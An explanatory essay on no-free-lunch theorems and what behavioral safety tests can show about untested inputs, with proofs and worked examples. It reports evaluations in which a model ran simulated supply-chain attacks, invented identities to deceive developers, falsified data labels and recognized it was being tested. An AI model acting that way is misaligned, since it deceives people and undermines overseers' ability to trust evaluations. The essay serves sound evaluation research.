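# No-free-lunch theorems and behavioral AI safety evaluation

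## What a behavioral safety test shows, and the argument against extrapolating from it

In a behavioral safety evaluation, an evaluator runs an AI model on chosen inputs and judges whether it is safe from the outputs alone, without using the model's internals. Developers and government institutes run such tests on new models, often before release. A test covers only the inputs the evaluator ran, but the evaluator wants to learn something about how the model will behave on the other inputs users will send.

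No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about generalizing from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Wolpert published the versions for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published versions for optimization in 1997. Roughly, if every function that could have produced the observations is given equal weight, all rules for predicting the unobserved cases do equally well on average. Applied to safety testing, this seems to mean that a model that passed every test is no more likely to behave well on a new input than one that failed them all. That conclusion depends on the equal weighting, which is easy to overlook when the argument is put into words.

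### One evaluation and its results

GPT-6 Astra is a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Astra would keep to a difficult cybersecurity exercise when tempted to go out of bounds with a supply-chain attack. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people download and build on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set-up. AISI placed the model in simulations of the exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection appeared to be on by accident. Other language models wrote the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real network or outside software.

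Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, about 12 percent. It invented identities to deceive developers and made harmless contributions to a simulated project to win trust for a malicious contribution. The instructions in those runs did not specify whether internet use was allowed. When AISI edited them to rule it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

In a second evaluation, AISI had Astra work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it had chances to sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage. A set of test results with no unsafe behavior is a *clean record*.

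*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI ran this kind of test on four earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each scenario combines a research goal with a research method. The designers also choose whether the research would alter or replace the tested model, and whether the model works alone or with a user. A second language model plays the user and the tools, and it can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or says it may be in a test. An automated grader flags possible sabotage. It flagged some transcripts from the four models, and human reviewers read a subset of these and judged every one they read to be a false alarm. A clean record therefore depends partly on human judgment about what counts as sabotage.

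The same caution applies to the supply-chain results. In its own account, published on September 28, AISI found that Astra attacked more often in simulation than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages and the system card's counts come from separate publications, so they should not be pooled, and neither should be read as a correction of the other. The zero for GPT-5.5 refers to completed attacks, so whether that model's record is clean depends on whether the evaluator counts an unfinished attack as unsafe.

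### What the evaluator saw and what the reader wants to know

AISI observed what one version of Astra did in a few families of simulated settings, with the classifiers that normally block such hacking switched off. Somebody deciding whether to deploy Astra wants to know whether it would attack a real open-source project or sabotage safety research at a real company. The runs don't directly show either, because none took place in a real project or company.

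Part of the extrapolation is from observed runs of a scenario to other runs of the same scenario, and running the scenario more times makes this part more reliable. If Astra's true attack rate under the stricter instructions is 0.4 percent and the runs are independent, an evaluator who ran that scenario only 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attack and reporting a clean record.

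Running the same scenario more times does not show how a model would behave in a different one. A change in the instructions changed Astra's rate by a factor of thirty, and an evaluator who had tested only one version would not have measured the rate under the other.

OpenAI reports that Astra often wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before acting, that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. It is unclear how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would act on real networks. The clean record on research sabotage raises the opposite concern, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

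### Safety functions and the number of possible inputs

An *input* is everything the model receives, including instructions, conversation and the output of its tools. The *safety function* assigns "safe" or "unsafe" to the model's behavior on each possible input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can lead to unsafe behavior in one run and safe behavior in the next. If the random numbers behind those choices are counted as part of the input, each input has only one verdict. *Tested inputs* are those on which somebody ran the model during the evaluation, and *untested inputs* are all the others. An evaluator knows the safety function on the tested inputs, if the grading is right, and wants to know it on the untested ones.

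The untested inputs are nearly all of them. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of only 100 tokens, and ignore the random numbers. There are 100,000, or 10^5, choices at each of 100 positions, hence

(10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts.

Testing a trillion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^30 of the 10^500 possible 100-token prompts. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain. A 100-token prompt is also short; an agent working through a simulated hacking exercise reads far more than that in tool output alone.

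*Limitations*, the last section of an online chapter on AI evaluations, raises the same difficulty for systems in which several models and tools interact, where each added pattern of interaction multiplies the number of scenarios. It gives the example of an evaluator who can explore 0.001 percent of them. Even that share would be far too many to test for 100-token prompts, since 0.001 percent of 10^500 prompts is 10^495.

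The number of possible safety functions is even larger. Each input can be safe or unsafe independently of the rest, so 10^500 inputs allow 2^(10^500) functions. Each test result eliminates half of the remaining functions, those with the opposite verdict on that input. After a million tests, 2^(10^500 − 1,000,000) functions still agree with every result. One of them labels every untested input safe, another labels every untested input unsafe, and the rest cover every combination in between.

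### The argument in numbered steps

To say anything about untested inputs, the evaluator has to weight these remaining functions. A *prior* assigns a weight to each possible safety function before any test results are known. An evaluator who expects a model to behave similarly on similar prompts gives more weight to functions with few abrupt switches. The *uniform prior* gives every possible safety function the same weight, which is equivalent to assuming that a separate fair coin toss decided the verdict on each input.

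With these terms, the argument against extrapolating from tests runs as follows.

1. Tests fix the safety function only on the tested inputs. Every way of filling in the untested inputs is consistent with the results.
2. Every way of filling them in deserves equal weight.
3. Therefore any extrapolation from the tested inputs to the untested ones is as good as its opposite. "It was safe in the tests, so it will be safe elsewhere" has no advantage over "it was safe in the tests, so it will be unsafe elsewhere."

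Suppose a model can receive only three inputs, and an evaluator has tested one of them and found the result safe. Four safety functions remain possible, because the other two inputs could be both safe, both unsafe, or one of each in either order. If the four functions are given equal weight, either untested input has a one-half chance of being safe, since it is safe under two of the four. If the tested input had been unsafe, four functions would still remain and the chance would still be one half, so the test result does not affect the forecast. The same reasoning holds for larger numbers of inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorems extend it to any prediction rule an evaluator might choose.

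Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. They also have to accept that a bad record is as uninformative about untested inputs as a clean one. Astra's 60 attacks then give no reason to expect a 61st on an input that AISI did not try. People who cite the theorems against clean records seldom want to give up the bad ones too, but if they assume a uniform prior, they have to.

### Where the disagreement lies

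Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, and evaluators state versions of it themselves. *Limitations* says that an evaluation can confirm that a model behaves in some way but cannot conclusively prove that it never does. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Souly and colleagues concede that their tests might miss a model with a real propensity for sabotage, since such a model might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for some other trigger.

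The choice of inputs adds to the difficulty. AISI designed the supply-chain evaluation after models had attacked real open-source repositories, so the evaluation tested for a kind of failure AISI already knew about. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to find them is still an open technical question.

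The dispute is over the second premise, that all completions of the safety function deserve equal weight. This premise is easy to overlook because "testing cannot prove that a model is safe" sounds like "testing gives no evidence about whether a model is safe." The first claim follows from the limited reach of tests alone, but the second also requires equal weighting, and evaluators do not reason as if that premise were true. Souly and colleagues describe their clean record as "initial evidence against" a propensity to sabotage research in one of the models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Under the uniform prior, a clean record could not be even initial evidence, because a thousand further clean runs would still leave the forecast for every untested input at one half.

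The evaluation firm Apollo Research also tested Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo still did not consider low rates of misbehavior in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had only a short testing period, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. These are reasons to discount this particular result. The same low rate would have been stronger evidence if Apollo had had more time and Astra had mentioned being evaluated less often. Under the uniform prior, neither change would matter, because no test result is evidence about how a model will behave in untested cases.

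The best argument for equal weights is that an evaluator who looks only at outputs has no reason to favor one completion over another, since all of them fit the outputs on tested inputs equally well. Any preference must indeed come from somewhere other than the test results, and evaluators should say where. But declining to state a preference is different from holding that all completions are equally probable, which is itself a strong claim about the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, has a related reply to the argument that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible. The reply is that the theorems hold over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences, while the actual universe is far from maximally random. Whether trained models are also far from random in the way that matters for safety is an empirical question.

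The underlying philosophical problem is much older than the theorems. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no reasoning can establish, without circularity, that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because citing the past success of such inferences already assumes this resemblance. The problem applies to bridges and medicines as much as to language models, and engineers still test bridges. The no-free-lunch argument goes further than Hume by adding a uniform prior, which treats every possible future as equally likely. With that assumption, it concludes that extrapolating from observed cases does no better than a coin toss, whereas Hume's argument shows only that such extrapolation lacks a proof.

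### The everyday sense of the phrase

People in AI also say "no free lunch" when they mean only that improving one thing makes another worse. A common example is the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, where a model trained to refuse more dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones as well. Measurements of both qualities in a model can support or contradict this claim. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessors both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones. If that is right, this particular gain in safety did not require making the model less helpful.

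Such a result neither confirms nor refutes a no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorems compare performance across all possible safety functions. If they all count equally, a prediction rule that does better than chance under some safety functions must do correspondingly worse under others. An evaluator who expects a model to behave similarly on tested and untested inputs will be wrong about models whose behavior reverses outside the test set. If such models are rare, the evaluator will make few of these errors.

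## What the no-free-lunch theorems state and how they are proved

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of results that rest on different assumptions. Some average over every possible function with equal weights. Others show only that each method fails on some problem, which requires no weighting. The averaging results all depend on counting the functions that agree with a given set of observations.

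### The counting proof

Let there be n possible inputs, and let a function attach one of k labels to each. For safety functions k is 2. With k choices at each of n inputs, there are k^n functions in all. Observing the labels of m inputs, where m is smaller than n, settles the function at those inputs and leaves k choices at each of the other n − m. The number of functions that agree with the observations is therefore

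k^(n−m).

Now take any unobserved input and any label, and count the functions that agree with the observations and also attach that label to that input. This settles one more input and leaves n − m − 1 open, so the number is

k^(n−m−1).

It is the same for all k labels. Dividing it by k^(n−m) gives 1/k, the share of the remaining functions behind each label.

The proof holds whichever labels the observer saw. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, present the result in this form and apply it to a statistician who starts from the uniform prior and updates it on evidence by Bayes' rule. After any number of observations, the statistician still assigns probability 1/k to each label at an unobserved input.

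In their example, the inputs and labels are both the numbers 0 to 18. Someone observes that a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to know where it maps 0. Most people would guess 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, with about 15 quintillion for each of the 19 possible answers. One of them maps x to the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, and it maps 0 to 9. People who prefer the function that maps every number to itself therefore have a reason other than the three observations. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one extrapolation over another that fits the same data.

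Holding back some data as a further check does not change this. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws functions at random from those that fit the rest of the data, tests each on the held-back inputs and keeps the first that passes. On inputs outside both sets, the chosen function is still no better than random.

Experience with earlier problems does not help either if the uniform weighting extends to whole sequences of problems. Suppose there are eight possible prompts, so that each model has one of 2^8 = 256 safety functions, and an evaluator knows the complete safety functions of a hundred earlier models. If we treat each model as an input and its safety function as the label, the same count gives each of the 256 functions probability 1/256 for the next model, even if all hundred earlier models were safe on every prompt.

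### Eight prompts, six of them tested

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the averaging result with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features. The same example works for prompts if the features are whether a prompt asks for code, whether it gives the model internet access, and whether it is in English. That makes eight possible prompts. Suppose an evaluator has tested the six that do not combine code with internet access, and the model was safe on all of them. The remaining two, one in English and one in another language, are untested.

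Of the 256 safety functions, 2^(8−6) = 4 agree with the six results. There are also four possible forecasts for the two untested prompts, and the table gives the share of these prompts that each forecast gets wrong.

| Forecast | Both are safe | Only the English one is unsafe | Only the other one is unsafe | Both are unsafe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
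| Only the English one unsafe | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the other one unsafe | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both unsafe | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A prediction rule, however elaborate, can only use the six results to choose a row, and every row averages 1/2, the same as choosing a row at random. One evaluator might forecast "both safe" because six out of six were safe, and another might forecast "both unsafe" because code and internet access are more dangerous together than apart. Both evaluators treat some columns as more likely than others, which is inconsistent with the equal weighting.

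The tie depends on how the evaluator scores errors. The table uses zero-one loss, under which a forecast is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives a probability p that a prompt is unsafe, and the penalty is the squared difference between p and the truth (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe). The average penalty is then (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which is 1/2 for a forecaster who is always certain and 1/4 for one who always answers fifty-fifty. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert pointed out that squared penalties allow such differences between methods before any data arrive. Penalizing some errors more than others has a similar effect. If the penalty for wrongly clearing a prompt is ten times the penalty for a false alarm, "both unsafe" has the lowest average penalty. Neither change makes the tests useful, because the best forecast under the equal weighting is the same whatever the six results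 were.

### The theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer

The eight-prompt example fixes which inputs are tested and gives each input one definite label. The theorem for machine learning drops both restrictions. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) proved that pure reasoning cannot link a good fit on the examples to low error elsewhere. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) showed that a learner's successes in some situations must come with equal failures in others. The best-known statement is in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Wolpert credits the name "no-free-lunch theorems" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

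A *learner* here is any rule that turns a sample of labeled inputs into a prediction for every input. A *target* is the true relation between inputs and labels, and it may involve chance, so that a model behaves unsafely on a given prompt in, say, one run out of fifty. *Off-training-set error* is the probability that the learner's prediction is wrong on a new case, given that the new input did not occur in the sample. With two labels, the theorem is that for every learner and every sample size smaller than the number of inputs,

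average over all targets of the expected off-training-set error = 1/2,

where the average gives all targets equal weight.

The proof extends the count to any sample and any input outside it. Averaged over the targets, both labels are equally likely at that input, whatever labels the sample contains, so any prediction there is wrong with probability 1/2. The average error over all unseen inputs and all samples is therefore also 1/2.

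The equal weighting applies only to the labels. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, Wolpert and Schaffer allowed the inputs to come from any distribution. So under this theorem, even if an evaluator samples prompts in the same proportions as users send them, the sample carries no information about the labels of the remaining prompts.

Wolpert also stated the result as a comparison: roughly, for any two learners, the first does better than the second on inputs outside the training set for as many targets as it does worse. In the table, "both safe" does better than "only the English one unsafe" in two columns and worse in the other two.

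The same holds for *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learners. It holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest and picks the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all targets with equal weight, the two procedures do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is hard to construct targets on which anti-cross-validation wins and that any scientist would prefer cross-validation. He takes this to show that scientists rely on an assumption about which targets are likely, one that nobody has managed to write down. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a 1995 reply to Schaffer, accepts the theorem but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

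### Why the theorem counts only unseen inputs

Learning theory more often measures error over all inputs, including those in the sample. Wolpert calls this i.i.d. error, for "independent and identically distributed", because the new case comes from the same source as the examples and may repeat one of them.

The learners would no longer tie under i.i.d. error, which also counts the prompts already tested. Suppose all eight prompts are equally likely to come up, and average the error over all 256 functions. An evaluator who remembers the six results and guesses the other two is wrong on one prompt on average, an error of 1/8. One who ignores the results and calls every prompt safe has an average error of 1/2. One who remembers the results and reverses them is wrong on all six tested prompts and, on average, one of the other two, an error of 7/8. These differences come entirely from how the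 evaluators use the recorded results, since all three have an average error of 1/2 on the two untested prompts.

When possible inputs vastly outnumber tested ones, the two measures are nearly equal. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) prove in *Generalization to Unseen Cases* that the measures never differ by more than the *sample coverage*, the probability that a new input already occurs in the sample. If all 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens were equally likely, a million different tested prompts would give a coverage of 10^−494. Actual users send some prompts often, so coverage in practice can be much higher.

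Roos and colleagues use this to dispute the more pessimistic readings of the theorem. A sample with few repeated inputs suggests that coverage is low, in which case ordinary guarantees about i.i.d. error carry over to unseen inputs with little loss. For one standard data set of 5,000 cases without repeats, they calculate that the i.i.d. error and the error on unseen inputs differ by at most 0.035, at 95 percent confidence. The guarantees require the examples and the later cases to come independently from the same source, but they do not require any prior, uniform or otherwise.

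This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because the two results average over different things. An ordinary guarantee fixes one function and considers all the samples it could produce; for every function, badly misleading samples are rare. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 prompts at random from an enormous set and the model is safe on all of them. If the model were unsafe on half the set, this would happen about once in a million times. Under the uniform prior, however, the model is almost certain to be unsafe on about half of the set. Somebody who holds that prior must therefore treat the 20 safe results as a one-in-a-million accident and still expect the model to be unsafe on half of the remaining prompts. Wolpert argues that such a guarantee supports no conclusion about the particular sample in hand without an assumption about which functions are likely. This is correct as a point about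 probability, but the uniform prior is itself such an assumption.

### The worst-case version

In a widely used 2014 textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a no-free-lunch theorem that assumes no prior. For every learner that sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4 but some other learner makes no errors.

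The figure of 1/4 comes from the same averaging as before. In a task where all inputs are equally likely, at least half of them are missing from the sample, and on these the learner errs half the time when averaged over all labelings. Its overall average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one labeling must give an error of 1/4 or more. A learner that always outputs this labeling, whatever the examples are, succeeds on it. The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad case exists, so the conclusion holds even if some labelings are far more probable than others.

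The conclusion is also much weaker than Wolpert's. It does not establish that all learners are equal or how common the bad cases are. If both untested prompts are unsafe, a forecast of "both safe" fails completely and a forecast of "both unsafe" succeeds. The conclusion holds even if such a model turns up once in a billion. Nobody could have picked the successful learner in advance, since it succeeds by already containing the answer.

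Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems really establish a statement of this kind. Their version is about data-only learners, which are fixed rules that draw conclusions from data and take no other input. For every data-only learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias that is wrong in some situation. They add that many standard methods take a second input, a set of candidate functions that the user picks for the problem, and that one can justify these methods relative to that choice.

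### Better methods without a best one

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves further results that need no weighting. In the simplest case, a predictor guesses each digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones from the digits before it. It succeeds on a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

For any predictor P, we can build a sequence by always choosing the digit that P does not guess next, so P is wrong at every step. A second predictor, Q, guesses the digits of this sequence until the data differ from it, then copies P. Q succeeds on this sequence. Every other sequence differs from it at some point, after which Q copies P, so Q also succeeds wherever P does. Q is therefore strictly better than P, and the same construction applied to Q gives a predictor that is better than Q. Belot calls results of this type "better-but-no-best" and quotes an early version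 from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who stated it for learning machines.

A different kind of result uses an "evil twin", a predictor that always guesses the opposite of another predictor P. The twin can never succeed on a sequence where P succeeds, because the two cannot both be right about the same digit.

Belot also shows that failures outnumber successes, again without assigning probabilities. If P succeeds on a sequence, the sequence consists of some finite beginning followed by the digits P guesses. There are only as many finite beginnings as whole numbers, but the endless sequences form a larger infinity, so P fails on nearly all of them in this sense. The same is true of Q, yet Q is better than P. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore point out that the better-but-no-best results go against the claim that all learners are equivalent.

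### The search theorem

A learner predicts labels for inputs it has not seen, whereas a search method chooses which input to look at next, usually to find a high or low value quickly. Red teaming is a search for inputs on which a model behaves unsafely. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider search methods that use all the values found so far to choose each new input. They count only distinct inputs, because many practical methods revisit old ones and the repeats would distort the comparison.

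Let f be a function, m a number of steps, and d a sequence of m values. For any two search methods a and b, the theorem is that

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds exactly the values d, in that order, in m steps on f, and the sum runs over all functions. Since both methods produce every sequence of values equally often, they also tie on any measure of success that depends only on the values found. If the aim is to find a maximum, a method that climbs toward higher values does no better on average than one that descends, and neither beats picking inputs at random.

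For methods that make no random choices, the proof is again a count. Method a always starts at the same input, so f must have the first value of d there. That value determines which input a tries next, and f must have the second value of d at that input. Continuing in this way fixes f at m different inputs and leaves k^(n−m) functions that produce d. Method b tries different inputs, but it also fixes f at m inputs, so the same number of functions produce d. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so the equality holds for it too. Wolpert and Macready prove a similar result for functions that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change.

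### When the search theorem holds exactly

The search theorem also holds for some sets smaller than the set of all possible functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that reshuffling which input gets which value, for any function in the set, produces a function that is also in the set. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) includes this condition in the theorem and examines when the average over such a set stops matching benchmark results.

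Reshuffling a safety function changes which prompts get the unsafe verdict, but not how many. The eight functions that make exactly one of the eight prompts unsafe therefore form a closed set. On that set, every method needs 4.5 tests on average to find the unsafe prompt. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives the formula for this average, which is the number of inputs plus one, divided by the number of wanted inputs plus one. If the unsafe prompt must be among the four with internet access, only four functions remain, and they don't form a closed set because reshuffling can move the unsafe verdict to a prompt without access. A method that tests the four prompts with access first then needs 2.5 tests on average, while one that tests them last needs 6.5.

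Igel and Toussaint (2001) first proved, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, that the share of closed sets is negligible. Another of their formulas gives only 511 closed sets among the roughly 10^77 nonempty sets of safety functions for eight prompts and two labels. But nobody chooses a set of problems at random from all possible sets, so this does not settle whether the sets that matter in practice are closed. Igel and Toussaint therefore also argue that most real problems involve some notion of neighboring inputs and some limit on how much a function varies between neighbors, and that reshuffling generally breaks such limits.

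Excluding just two of the 256 safety functions is enough to show this. These two functions give opposite verdicts on any two prompts that differ in only one of the three features, and each makes four prompts unsafe. The function that makes exactly the four prompts with internet access unsafe is still in the set, but some reshufflings of it yield the excluded functions. The set is therefore not closed, and the methods no longer tie on every measure of success. The resulting advantage may be tiny, and Igel and Toussaint call it the possibility of a free appetizer rather than a free lunch.

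The theorem also extends to functions with unequal probabilities. All search methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions with the same number of inputs at each value have the same probability. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose f and g are reshufflings of each other and f is more probable. One method reads every input in a fixed order. Another reads them in the reshuffled order, so it finds the same sequence of values on g that the first finds on f. If success means finding that exact sequence, the first method succeeds with the probability of f and the second with the lower probability of g.

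For safety functions, this condition means that the probability of a set of results depends only on how many inputs are unsafe, not on which ones. Statisticians call it *exchangeability*. The uniform prior satisfies it, but so do many priors under which tests are informative. Suppose an evaluator considers every number of unsafe prompts from zero to eight equally likely, and every arrangement of a given number equally likely. No order of testing is then better than any other, so the search theorem holds. But after six safe results, each of the two remaining prompts has a 7/8 chance of being safe, compared with 1/2 under the uniform prior, so the prediction theorem fails.

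| Theorem | Average taken over | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting result, as in Ebtekar and colleagues | All functions that agree with the observations | Finitely many inputs and labels; equal weights | Each of the k labels has probability 1/k at every unseen input |
| Prediction theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer | All targets, and the samples drawn from them | Equal weights for targets; any distribution of inputs; zero-one loss on unseen inputs only | With two labels, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 |
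| Worst-case theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Samples within a single task, not tasks | A sample of at most half the possible inputs; no prior over tasks | Every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some task that another learner solves perfectly |
| Better-but-no-best result of Belot | Nothing | Endless binary sequences; success means being right from some point on | For every predictor, another succeeds on all the same sequences and on more |
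| Search theorem of Wolpert and Macready | All functions | Equal weights; no input visited twice | Any two search methods find each sequence of values equally often |
| Permutation condition of Schumacher, Vose and Whitley | All functions in a chosen set | Equal weights within the set; no input visited twice | All search methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation |
| Nonuniform search theorem of Igel and Toussaint | All functions, weighted by their probabilities | Any probabilities; no input visited twice | All search methods tie if and only if functions that are reshufflings of each other have equal probability |

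## The theorems restated for someone testing a model

Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem is about a learner that predicts labels it has not seen. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator is the learner. The tested model only produces the behavior that the evaluator labels "safe" or "unsafe".

| In the theorems | In a behavioral evaluation |
|---|---|
| Learner | The evaluator, or the rule that turns results into a forecast |
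| Target | The model's safety function |
| Training data | The test record |
| Prediction for an unseen input | The forecast for an untested input |
| Off-training-set error | How often the forecast is wrong on untested inputs |
| Search method | A red team's way of choosing the next input |

Software engineers have long worked under the same conditions in black-box testing, where the tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model evaluation to this kind of testing, which can show that a program meets its specification on the execution paths the tester tried, but not whether it does on the others. The paper adds that many evaluators, unlike software testers, want to know what values lie behind the behavior, and two hypotheses about those values can predict the same behavior throughout one kind of test and different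 behavior elsewhere. The theorems apply even if the evaluator asks only whether the model's behavior on each input is safe.

The mapping also assumes that the model stays fixed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that even unlimited black-box access cannot certify that a model will remain aligned after further training, because two models can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same update. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u × v, where u and v are two of its stored numbers. If u is 0, the output is 0 whether v is 1 or 100, so testing every possible input would not reveal v. But a training step changes u in proportion to v, so when v is 100, u moves 100 times as far and the product u × v changes 10,000 times as much. An updated model therefore has a new safety function, and the evaluator needs a reason to think the old test record still applies.

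### Whether the model generalizes from its safety training

Discussions of the theorems often confuse the evaluator's problem with the model's. Developers train a model on examples of safe behavior and hope it will also behave safely on requests unlike those examples. In the model's problem, the learner is the model, the data come from safety training, and the target is the behavior the developers want.

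In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) treat a model's response to a restricted request as a series of decisions about which tokens to include, and they count a mistake whenever a decision departs from the safest response the model could give. Littlestone's dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee not to exceed. Under a standard hypothesis in complexity theory, no reasonably fast algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people without full access to the safe responses may be unable to predict how many mistakes a model will make, and that this also hinders attackers. Their result is about how hard a quantity is to compute, and it does not give all functions equal weight.

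A model and its evaluator can each generalize well or badly, independently of the other. Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests in English, but it still answers them in every other language. The model has generalized badly, but an evaluator who sees it fail in French and Korean and predicts that it will fail in Turkish has generalized well. If the model had refused in every language, an evaluator who still expected it to fail in Turkish would be wrong.

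One no-free-lunch theorem applies to the model and another to the evaluator. Safety training gives the model no advantage on new requests when performance is averaged over all possible standards of safe behavior. Similarly, testing gives the evaluator no advantage in predicting results on untested inputs, averaged over all possible safety functions. Evidence about how models generalize matters to the evaluator because it makes some safety functions more probable than others. However, a model that generalizes badly from its training may still be easy to predict.

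### When outputs are sampled at random

There are two ways to fit random outputs into the theorems, and they treat repeated runs differently.

One way to handle a model's random sampling is to count the random numbers behind its word choices as part of the input. If the uniform prior covers every combination of prompt and random numbers, then even repeated runs of one prompt give no information about further runs of it. With 10,000 possible settings of the random numbers per prompt, this prior also implies that nearly every prompt has an unsafe rate between 48 and 52 percent.

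The other is to give each prompt an unsafe rate, a kind of target that Wolpert's theorem allows. Suppose the evaluator considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and treats the rates of different prompts as independent. After s safe runs of a prompt and no unsafe ones, the chance that the next run of that prompt is unsafe is 1/(s + 2). After 98 safe runs, it is 1 in 100. For a prompt nobody has tried, the chance is still one half.

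Most evaluators would accept that repeated runs of a prompt are evidence about how the model responds to it, because the random numbers in each run come from the same source. Anyone who accepts this has already rejected the uniform prior over combinations of prompts and random numbers. It is harder to decide whether results on one prompt are evidence about the model's responses to another.

### What a clean record predicts under the uniform prior

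Two evaluators have both seen a clean record. One predicts that every untested input is safe, and the other predicts that every one is unsafe. For any safety function, the shares of untested inputs they get wrong add up to 1, because exactly one of them is right about each input. Each function that fits the record has a mirror image, which assigns the same labels to the tested inputs and the opposite labels to the untested ones. If the first evaluator is wrong about 30 percent of untested inputs under one function, the second is wrong about 30 percent under its mirror image. The uniform prior gives both functions the same weight, so the evaluators have equal expected errors, and each must be one half because they add up to 1.

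Applied to testing, the theorem means that under the uniform prior, a rule that predicts safe behavior from a clean record has the same expected error on untested inputs as a rule that predicts unsafe behavior from that record.

The choice between two models still matters despite the tie. Suppose model A was safe on every tested input, model B was unsafe on every one, and 10 percent of users' inputs repeat tested ones. Under the uniform prior, A is expected to be unsafe on 45 percent of users' inputs and B on 55 percent, a difference that comes entirely from the repeated inputs.

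### The red-teaming version

The search theorem is the relevant one for a red team, because the team chooses which inputs to test. Suppose K of M possible inputs lead to unsafe behavior, every arrangement of these K failures is equally likely, and the team never repeats an input. Every result before the first failure is "safe", so even a team that uses earlier results to choose its next input follows a single predetermined order until it finds a failure.

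The K failures divide the M − K safe inputs in that order into K + 1 stretches: one before the first failure, one after the last, and one between each neighboring pair. Some stretches may be empty. Their expected lengths are equal. To see why, bend the order into a circle and add an extra marker where its two ends meet. The marker and the failures are then K + 1 randomly placed points on a circle, and no stretch between neighboring points is special. Each stretch therefore has an expected length of (M − K)/(K + 1). The team has to get through the first stretch and then run one more test, which gives Igel and Toussaint's formula for the expected number of tests:

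(M − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (M + 1)/(K + 1).

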